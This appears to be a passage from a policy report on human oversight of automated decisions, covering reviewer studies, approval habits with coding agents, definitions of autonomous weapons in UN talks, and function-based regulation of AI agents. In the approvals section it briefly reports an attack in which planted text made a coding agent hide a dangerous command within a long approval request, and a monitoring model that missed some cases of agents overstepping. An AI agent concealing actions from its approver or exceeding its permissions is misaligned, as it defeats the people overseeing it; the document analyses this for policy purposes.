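Not every study finds that people trust software too much. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than identical advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the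 expert. The civil servants did not show that pattern, possibly because a recent national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made them wary.

Reviewers can also make decisions worse by overruling good recommendations. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that had introduced job tests. They found that managers who overruled the test results more often hired employees who left sooner. A regulator therefore can't treat a high rate of overrides as proof of good review. However, length of employment is only one measure of a good hire and does not capture discrimination.

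*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. It finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests people mostly cannot. Worse, requiring oversight can legitimise a flawed system. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when the algorithm fails, that official takes the blame instead of the people who chose the algorithm.

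Before using an algorithm, Green would require an agency to justify using one and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the agency's case. This is a better test than asking whether a person was present, but it is demanding. A city agency could study whether oversight of a benefits system works, but a florist buying the recruitment assistant could not, so the vendor would have to supply the evidence for small employers.

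### Approval habits with AI agents

AI agents increase the number of approvals, because an agent may ask before each action rather than once at the end. Coding agents are the best-studied case. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of its requests.

That figure alone does not show that users are rubber-stamping requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the user refuses 70. Those refusals may include all ten harmful requests or none of them. An approval rate is informative only if we also know what share of the approved requests were harmful, which is much harder to measure.

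Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it around 750 times, the share was above 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in instead of approving every step. This may well be better oversight for code, which a user can usually test and undo, but it suits rejection emails less well because the sender can't take them back.

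Frequent approval requests also create a security weakness. In 2025 researchers at Checkmarx, a security company, showed that an attacker could plant text that made a coding agent display a long, harmless-looking request with the dangerous command scrolled out of view. The user had the authority to refuse and as much time as they wanted, but lacked the information they needed to decide.

Developers have started to replace some approvals with other controls. Anthropic found in its own use that confining the agent to permitted files and network addresses cut the number of approval requests by 84%. Someone who faces 400 requests an hour would then face 64, with 56 seconds for each instead of nine. In the company's auto mode, a second model screens actions in place of the user. That model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A tired person might miss more,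 but a second model does not count as human involvement under the California and UK tests.

### When human review works

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They did this even though they did not know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the recommendation.

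Unlike the manager with 400 rankings, these workers knew things that the score did not reflect, because they had taken the call themselves and could look up the family's records. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, but the combination tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI alone.

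A reviewer therefore needs independent knowledge of the case as well as authority and time, and should preferably have that knowledge before seeing the score. Colorado's first standard would have rewarded employers for arranging this. None of the five rules requires employers to measure whether their reviewers catch errors, although an employer could do so easily by including a few deliberately wrong rankings among those under review.

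The manager could also do more good with the hour by reading 30 random applications without seeing their ranks, then comparing their own judgments with the software's, instead of spreading the time over all 400 people. This would give about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 20 bad mistakes. A few such checks could reveal that the software marks down older applicants, which spending nine seconds on each person never would. The check would do nothing for most of the people already misjudged, so they would need a way to appeal. If 20 of the 400 appealed, a second hour would allow three minutes for each.

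Appeals are limited too, because they help only the people who file them. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal its denials, and those patients at least knew they had a bill to pay. Rejected applicants often do not know they were scored, so the notices in the Colorado and California rules are more important than they look.

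## Definitions of autonomous weapons in international talks

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how much people are involved. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2017 the talks moved to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

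The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a new rule. A definition therefore has to satisfy the countries that own the weapons as well as those that want to ban them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

### Supporting a ban and keeping the weapon

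A state that wants to keep a weapon can still support a ban if the definition leaves that weapon out. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not cover lasers that measure distances or disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if they sometimes blind a soldier. Armies could therefore accept the ban without giving up equipment they relied on.

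A narrow ban can still do some good, as this one did by outlawing a cruel weapon before armies had deployed it widely. But a definition can be so narrow that the ban covers nothing. If a legislature outlawed hiring software that nobody can switch off, the vendor of the recruitment assistant could support the law without changing its product.

### Four definitions

China's 2018 working paper gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic features:

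- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough force to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

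The UK's former definition came from military doctrine on unmanned aircraft, published in 2011 and restated in 2017. Under it, an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. A machine that followed set rules counted as "automated" rather than autonomous.

The US definition, which Air University calls the most common, comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive. It is based on the operator's role rather than the weapon's sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. Under the current version, from January 2023, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had removed "human" before "operator", but the change made little difference because the directive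 defines an operator as a person.

President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026, due within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words as the Pentagon. Its definition, as quoted by Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. In 2015 the ICRC explained that "select" included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, which makes its definition very broad.

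### Three weapons

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980. It finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles and aircraft without input from the crew during the engagement, although they can switch it off.

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones and attacks the source of a match without a person approving the strike.

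The third weapon is a hypothetical drone with software trained on photographs to recognise tanks. Its crew sends it to search an area ten kilometres across and attack any enemy tank it finds. They can recall it, and its software does not change during the flight.

| Definition | Phalanx gun | Harpy munition | Tank-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | No | No | No |
| UK, former | No | No | Probably not |
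| US, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red Cross | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three comes close to meeting China's definition. If an enemy jammed the drone's radio so that nobody could recall it, the drone would have one more of the five features, but it would still attack only targets it identified as tanks and would not learn from the experience. An army would have little reason to buy a weapon with all five features, since it might attack the army's own troops.

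Sari recounts that Britain applied its own definition to the Phalanx in 2018, telling the expert group that such a gun can detect a target from parameters its controller has set but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. The drone recognises tanks without understanding why its commander wants them destroyed, so it probably would not count as autonomous under the British definition either. A drone controlled by a language model that could interpret a written order might count.

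The Phalanx clearly counts as an autonomous weapon under the US definition, which expressly includes weapons that operators can override, according to DefenseScoop (2023). This classification does not require the Pentagon to give up the gun. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets.

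The drone is harder to classify under the US rules than the table suggests. The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the Pentagon reads that phrase, which could cover a drone whose software recognises a particular formation. If the crew ordered the drone to attack "the tank column on the coast road", the Pentagon might class it as semi-autonomous, even though the software would decide which vehicles belonged to the column.

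### Criticism and replies

The House of Lords' committee on artificial intelligence, in its 2018 report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, criticised the British definition for differing from those most other governments used. The committee thought this limited Britain's part in the international debate, and recommended a definition the same as, or similar to, that of other governments. The Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to change the definition.

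The ministry later stopped using the definition but did not replace it. A second Lords committee, which published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023, was surprised that the government had no working definition. It thought ministers could write a lasting one, and that Britain needed it to make policy and take a full part in the talks. The government refused again, because a narrow definition might soon be out of date and could hold up those talks.

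The worry about fixing terms too early is reasonable for a definition that describes a technology, but weaker for one based on what the operator does. The American test dates from 2012 and fits the tank-hunting drone without amendment, though CSIS argues that the test now needs revising. Britain was also willing to discuss wording in 2023, when it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons.

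Some governments worry that a wide definition could outlaw defences they already have. A ban on the Phalanx would put sailors at risk and do little for civilians, who are seldom near the missiles it shoots down. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives reasons why older defensive weapons are less worrying. Their users are nearby and can switch them off, and their targets are simple enough for an operator to understand what might make the weapon fire. Newer weapons move around more, work in swarms and recognise more complicated targets.

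These are good reasons to treat the Phalanx leniently, but a treaty could do so without a narrow definition. It could classify the gun as autonomous and then exempt it, or apply less strict requirements to it, as the Pentagon did.

Another common response was to ask for a more precise definition. At the expert group's session in March 2026, some delegations warned that the draft could cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armies can use lawfully. Others had argued the year before that narrower wording would create loopholes. Both concerns were reasonable, because a homing missile and a tank-hunting drone can use similar sensors. They differ in whether a person chose the particular target.

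### What the definitions reveal about motive

There is good evidence that China's definition would have protected its own weapons programme, but this does not show that China wrote it for that purpose. The five features exclude every weapon in the table, and a ban on that class would have required China to give up almost nothing. In April 2018 China also said that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, which would have left it free to develop them.

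No public document records why China chose the features in its definition of autonomous weapons. China may have been worried about uncontrollable weapons, or it may have wanted a ban that other military powers would accept.

The case against Britain is weaker. Its definition appeared in 2011, three years before the talks began, so nobody can have written it to influence them. Keeping the definition after the Lords' criticism looks more suspicious, because it made it easy for ministers to say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to build any. But the ministry would also have kept it if it simply disliked rewriting its doctrine.

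At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said there was no convincing case for new restrictions and spoke of the weapons' big advantages, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also shows that a wide definition does not imply support for a treaty. Its definition covers all three weapons, but it has resisted binding rules on them.

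### Two tiers and a wider definition

Many governments now favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The version the Red Cross proposed in 2021 would ban those that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It would limit where and when armies could use the others, and against which targets.

Under this approach a government has less to fear from a wide definition, because a weapon it covers may only need safeguards. Governments argue instead about the boundary between the tiers. In a 2022 paper, China used much the same five features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and called others acceptable if they always stayed under human control. If a treaty defined its upper tier that way, the ban would again cover almost nothing, however wide the overall definition was.

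The expert group developed its own definition between 2024 and 2026 in a "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair kept revising. The group's mandate, as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Delegates could therefore agree on wording before agreeing on whether it would become law.

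The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The laws of war already forbid most of this. The draft would add more through its safeguards for other weapons, under which states should limit the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks. States should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it cannot significantly change its mission by learning in the field.

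The draft treats two of China's five features, being unstoppable and being able to learn, as faults that states should prevent in any autonomous weapon. The 2018 paper required both before a weapon counted as autonomous. None of the three weapons in the table would necessarily be illegal under the draft, but the drone's crew would need to limit its search and keep a way to call it off.

### Arguing over "identify" and "select"

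The group spent much of its time on which tasks a weapon has to perform by itself:

| Version | What the system does without human intervention |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Identifies, selects and engages a target, or supports these tasks |
| November 2024 | Identifies and/or selects, and engages |
| May 2025 | Selects and engages |
| December 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages |
| September 2026 | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging, with loss of life |

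Each added task gives a government another way to argue that a weapon falls outside the definition. Suppose an analyst marks five tanks on a map and a drone decides which two to attack. The November 2024 wording would cover the drone because it selects its targets. Under the December 2025 wording, the drone's owner could argue that it falls outside the definition because the analyst identified the targets.

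The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025 because a system normally has to identify a target before it can select one. Several delegations objected that these are distinct phases of targeting, and the word was restored. Sari found at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates, from detecting an object to judging that it is a lawful target.

Sari thinks the group should have focused its definition on how the operator and the system divide the work of identifying and selecting targets. A person nearly always decides what kind of thing the weapon should look for, so even an autonomous weapon does only part of that work. The draft moved in this direction. By June 2026, it stated that a weapon could still count as autonomous if people had chosen the characteristics of its targets, but not if they had chosen the specific target or group of targets. That would exclude an ordinary guided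 missile, but the word "group" is open to the same dispute as the Pentagon's phrase.

The division of work matters under the laws of war, which require people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari argues that this duty applies to the actual object attacked, so some of the checking has to happen after the software has found a vehicle. Before launch, the drone's crew know only that they are looking for tanks. The Red Cross suggests instead that people must finish verifying before they launch the weapon, which would restrict the drone much more.

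### The text of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a person operating the system.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, calls the formula a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". That excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser, although the chair thought it meant the same as the old one. In a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that find and confirm a target may change from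 one attack to the next, so people can't always tell in advance which parts belong to the autonomous weapon. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need a legal review.

The reference to loss of life could narrow the definition. Read alone, it might exclude a gun that can hit only missiles, since missiles carry no people. The Phalanx would still count because it can also shoot down aircraft.

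Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, but it still saw a solid basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gave a similar assessment. Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

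### Pressure from the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so one country cannot block a resolution. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), has a chapter on definitions. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a second resolution, by 166 votes to 3, which set up consultations in New York. The United States supported both resolutions but voted with Russia against a third in committee in November 2025.

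These resolutions are not binding, but they show that most governments want rules, and they give those governments somewhere else to meet. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

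The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the group's report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal shrank. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets to mark them as disputed. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", although hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

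The conference adopted that weaker version. The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Any party can still block a protocol at the end.

According to Løvold, the dispute on the last night was about legal force, not which weapons were autonomous. The parties already had a characterisation of autonomous weapons that Russia, China, Britain and the United States had all let through in September. It may have been easier to agree on because no duties depended on it, and some of these states could reopen it if that changed.

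Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. They could then choose a wide definition. Russia and the United States would probably not join, so the treaty would at first bind mainly the countries that least needed it. It might still make the weapons harder for other countries to defend in public.

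### Human involvement between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made a narrower statement, affirming that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment concerns one identifiable decision, so it does not depend on a definition of an autonomous weapon.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

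Neither phrase settles how a country could use any of the three weapons. A person switches on the Phalanx, chooses where the Harpy will search and tells the drone to look for tanks, so a government could claim that humans are involved in using all three. A stricter reading would require a person to approve each target, which would rule out using the Harpy as designed and make the Phalanx too slow to stop a missile. Approval can also become a formality, as it does when a manager has nine seconds to review each job applicant. The two governments would need to specify which decisions they mean, and what the person must know and be able to stop, before either could tell whether the other was complying.

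## Criteria based on what a system does

A function-based criterion classifies a system by what it does. It is the main alternative to rules based on a product's name or on what its maker says it is for. If two companies build hiring software in different ways and sell it under different names, but both products do the same things to the same people, a function-based criterion must classify them alike.

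A rule about "what a system does" can refer to its task, its technical mechanism or its effect on people, and drafters often run these together:

| The rule refers to | Example from a hiring law | When someone can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "Software that ranks job applicants" | Before sale | The same harm through another task, such as hiding job adverts from people over 40 |
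| Mechanism | "Software that uses machine learning to rank job applicants" | Before sale, with access to the code | A hand-written formula that deducts points for an early graduation date |
| Effect | "Software that lowers older applicants' chances of an interview" | After use, with good records | Harm that nobody has measured yet |

Task and effect are both functions, but mechanism is not, because two products could produce identical rankings by different methods and a rule based on mechanism would cover only one of them. Judge Lin's question about which function employers had delegated to Workday concerned a task. The EU AI Act's "intended purpose" also concerns a task, but mainly as the provider describes it. The UK's self-driving test also requires that the vehicle can do what its maker intends.

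Drafters often choose a mechanism as the criterion because engineers can identify it and because it usually accompanies the harm when the law is written, though one can later occur without the other.

### A telephone law tied to a mechanism

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans companies from using an "automatic telephone dialing system" to make most calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed. According to *Supreme Court Sides with Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban* (Levenson, 2021), the equipment must be able to "store or produce" numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. Telemarketers at the time used such generators to call numbers they did not know, one after another, and some of those numbers belonged to emergency services.

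Facebook had a security feature that texted users when an unknown device or browser tried to open their accounts. Noah Duguid received several of these texts in 2014, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). He had not agreed to receive them, and he sued. Facebook's system took his number from a database rather than generating it.

The case depended on whether the words about a number generator applied to "store" as well as "produce". If they applied only to "produce", the ban would cover any equipment that stored and dialled numbers. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the equipment must use a generator whether it stores or produces numbers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Duguid's reading "would capture virtually all modern cell phones" and take a "chainsaw" to a problem for which Congress had meant to use a "scalpel"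 (quoted in Law & Crime).

Norton Rose Fulbright's *TCPA update SCOTUS clarifies TCPA auto dialer requirements* explains that the ruling overturned decisions by a federal appeals court that had let people sue over systems that only store and dial numbers. A company that generates and calls ten consecutive numbers uses an "automatic telephone dialing system", but a company that texts ten million numbers from a stored list now does not, even though the people who receive the calls or texts can't tell the difference.

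The Court probably read the statute correctly. At the hearing, according to SCOTUSblog, Sotomayor asked whether updating the law was Congress's job. Duguid's reading would not have fixed the law, because it only replaced a rare mechanism with a very common one. Congress could instead have regulated sending one message to more than, say, 1,000 people who had not agreed to receive it. That rule would cover the ten million texts and leave out ordinary phone users. It might still not have helped Duguid, because Facebook sent each security alert separately.

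Another part of the same Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", which describes what the person who answers hears. This wording has lasted better. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission applied it to AI-generated voices without Congress having to amend it.

### Permission to handle people's money

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has taken a task-based approach to AI agents. On 24 November 2026 it set out its expectations for banks, technology companies and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, because Parliament sets the boundary of what the FCA regulates. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, authorised information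 services, credit broking and financial advice as activities that may need authorisation.

Suppose an app compares loans for its users. If it starts applying for the cheapest loan on a user's behalf, the company behind it may need authorisation as a credit broker, even if the company's name, staff and most of its code stay the same.

Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. This is a good first approximation, as the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. But regulation also covers advice and promotions, and an agent can give advice without moving money.

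Parliament had already defined the regulated activities for human brokers and ordinary websites, so the FCA did not need a definition of "agent" for any of this. A bank that buys an agent from another company remains responsible for it and has to understand how autonomous it is. Banks also have to consider whether to accept payments that a customer's agent orders. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA says consumers can limit an agent in two ways, by approving each transaction or by letting it work within limits set in advance.

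### Traders who approve what software decided

EU financial law defines algorithmic trading by the task a system performs and the degree of human involvement. *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), an answer from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, quotes the definition: trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders", such as their timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention".

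If a trader decides to buy 100,000 shares, and software splits the purchase into 200 orders of 500 and chooses when to send each one, that is algorithmic trading. It would not be if the software only chose which exchange received the order. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is also outside the definition, unless an algorithm then carries out the trade.

In a briefing for national regulators, ESMA (2026) says that the definition covers a firm's trading if an algorithm determines any of an order's parameters, even if a trader approves every order. On ESMA's reading, a trading firm therefore gains nothing from having a person approve its orders, whereas an employer can gain something under the GDPR by having a manager approve a ranking.

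Under this reading, the words "limited or no human intervention" add little to the definition, and the briefing is not binding. But a more detailed regulation, which the UK kept after leaving the EU and which Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces, supports this reading. Under that regulation, human intervention is limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order "according to pre-determined parameters". The phrase "pre-determined parameters" fits a fixed trading program better than an AI agent that works out its own approach.

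### Listing an agent's actions

A function-based rule requires somebody to find out what the system does. Nannini and colleagues propose that providers inventory an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people before classifying it. Their reason is that the vast majority of agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so the design gives little indication of which laws apply. The field an agent works in, the kind of actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects are much better indicators.

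The inventory for the recruitment assistant would have at least three entries. The assistant ranks applicants using CVs and the employer's applicant database. It emails rejections through the employer's mail system. It also buys adverts from a jobs website using the vacancy details and a payment account, which affects the employer, the website and anyone who never sees the advert.

Nannini and colleagues also sort common agents into nine categories and list the laws each is likely to trigger. The recruitment assistant fits two of them. Ranking and rejecting applicants falls under recruitment, which they mark as high-risk under the AI Act. Managing advertising campaigns falls under sales and marketing, where they list transparency and privacy rules but no high-risk duties. A vendor that checked only the marketing category would miss that targeted job adverts are also high-risk. The inventory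 is more reliable than the categories for a product that has several functions.

Someone still has to decide how finely to divide the actions. A vendor could enter "manages recruitment" as a single action or list every change to every score. ESMA has faced the same problem with trading firms, which may treat many strategies as one or claim to have thousands. It says each strategy must pursue a defined objective, produce observable behaviour, and be separately testable. "Ranks applicants for a vacancy" would meet that standard.

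### Four questions about each action

A regulator could combine these rules into four questions and put them to every action on the inventory:

1. **What can it change without approval?** This decides whether any duties apply. Approval counts only if there is meaningful human involvement. ESMA's stricter position would give an employer no reason to have a manager read applications properly.
2. **Can anyone undo the change?** The harder it is to undo, the more testing the action needs beforehand.
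3. **Whom does it affect?** Duties should be stricter if the action affects outsiders who did not choose the software and may not know about it.
4. **Who can stop it?** Whoever can stop the action should have a duty to watch it.

Stopping an agent has to be possible in practice. ESMA expects a trading firm that buys an algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. CMS's *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services* raises the question of whether financial firms could suspend an agent without disrupting their regulated services. An employer that has dismissed its recruiters may be free to switch off its recruitment assistant but unable to recruit without it.

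With an interview scheduler added, the answers for a supermarket chain with 10,000 applicants would look like this:

| Action | Change without meaningful approval | Can anyone undo it? | Whom it affects | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants | Whose applications the managers read | Only until somebody else gets the job | Applicants, who may not know about the ranking | The employer, or the vendor for all its customers |
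| Emailing rejections | Applicants learn that they are out, after a manager's bulk approval | Partly, with a second email | Applicants | The employer |
| Buying adverts | The employer owes money | Only if the jobs website agrees | The employer, and people who never see the advert | The employer or its bank |
| Booking interviews | Calendar entries | Yes, in a minute | Applicants and managers, slightly | The employer |

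Ranking and rejecting candidates would bring the strictest duties, such as regular bias tests, records and a way to appeal. Booking interviews might need only a log. Buying adverts needs a check on who sees them and a spending limit, which ESMA's briefing shows how to set. Trading firms must apply their limits to the whole purchase as well as to each small order, in case the software keeps sending small ones. The recruitment assistant likewise needs a limit on its total spending, because a limit of €100 per advert would still let it spend €20,000 on 200 adverts.

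The same software would create no duties if it were used by a florist who reads all 12 applications, because its ranking would change nothing without the florist's real involvement. The vendor cannot know in advance whether an employer will read every application, so some of the duties have to fall on the employer.

Suppose a legislature writes a label-based rule for "software sold as an autonomous hiring agent". The vendor calls its product an assistant and mentions the approval button, so the rule does not apply to the supermarket's ranking or rejections. A rival sells a program that only books interviews and advertises it as an "AI hiring agent", so all the duties apply to it. The rule gets both products wrong, but an inspector could apply it in five minutes by reading two websites. To answer the four questions, the inspector would need the inventory and the supermarket's records of how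 many applications its managers opened.

The questions also distinguish between two systems that the scoring schemes handled poorly. A dam controller that opens floodgates by itself makes a change that affects a whole town and that nobody can undo, while a thermostat affects one household, which can turn it down. The questions don't cover dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon, so a capability threshold is still needed for that. No regulator appears to use the four questions together, and two inspectors could disagree about how hard a rejection is to undo.

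### Changing, combining and splitting functions

One difficulty with these criteria is that software changes after its release. Business Quarter describes how an app that at first only presents financial information could later gain functions that need authorisation, and the FCA intends to keep assessing these services as they change. According to ESMA's briefing, trading firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, such as retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data supplier or altering the controls that shut the algorithm down. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

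Asking what a system *can* change also helps here. An agent with access to email can send rejections even if it never has, so a vendor can list the permission before anyone uses it. The company would reassess the agent when granting it a new permission, and granting one leaves a record. Gradual changes in how an agent ranks people leave no such record, and only repeated tests would find them.

General-purpose agents are harder to regulate because one product may both arrange loans and rank job applicants. For actions, a regulator can attach duties to each function, and a vendor that does not want to become a credit broker can stop its agent from submitting loan applications. This works less well for advice. Fatchett's *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* challenges the FCA's published position that people who use general-purpose language models are not receiving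 regulated financial advice. A person who sells their shares because a chatbot suggested it may lose as much as a person whose agent sold them.

Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI for the FCA, called on the government in July 2026 to examine whether financial rules should cover the use of models such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*. For now, the FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial advice and to back them with operational safeguards. A label would not remove the difficulty of deciding whether the rules should cover these products, because the label "general-purpose" is what currently keeps them outside the rules on advice.

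Companies can also split a function between them. One firm's software might generate trading orders and another's might execute them, so each could say the other was doing the algorithmic trading. ESMA treats the firm that executes the orders as engaged in algorithmic trading, and if both firms engage in it, both have the duties. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* says it is unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant it only for outsourcing.

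Making the last firm in the chain responsible works for trading, because that firm can refuse an order, but it would work badly for hiring. If one vendor scored applicants and another sent the emails, the email vendor would be responsible for rankings it had never seen. The employer chose both products and can stop using either, so under the fourth question the employer would be responsible. The scoring vendor should then have to give the employer enough information to test the scores.

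Small firms have a fair complaint about broad wording. In the Duguid case, Facebook's lawyer argued that Duguid's reading might make every smartphone user liable. The Act lets people claim $500 for each unlawful call or text, so someone who texted 20 people without permission could have faced a $10,000 claim. The FCA admits in its report on the limits of its powers that the spread of AI makes those limits harder to define.

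Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by listing what a rule excludes. The definition of algorithmic trading excludes systems that only route orders, confirm them or process trades afterwards, and ESMA gives examples of what the definition covers. A hiring law could exclude interview scheduling and acknowledgement emails. Regulators can also answer questions before a product goes on sale, as the FCA does through its support services for new firms. This still takes time, which small companies can spare less easily than large ones, so light duties and a chance to correct honest mistakes would be sensible for them.

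### Where a label works better

A label is the right criterion when the label itself causes harm. Calling a car "self-driving" may lead a driver to believe that it drives itself and to stop watching the road, so a rule about who may use that term has to refer to the term.

Labels also suit light duties that apply before a product has done anything. If a vendor only has to register a product and name a contact person, a wrong classification does little harm, and investigating the product's functions would take more work than the duty itself.

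Companies may even want the "agent" label. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, Senator Mark Warner's bill on AI agents would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. If customers came to prefer registered agents, vendors would have a reason to join the registry. Some vendors might then falsely claim to be trustworthy, so the registry's operators would have to check what each agent does before listing it.
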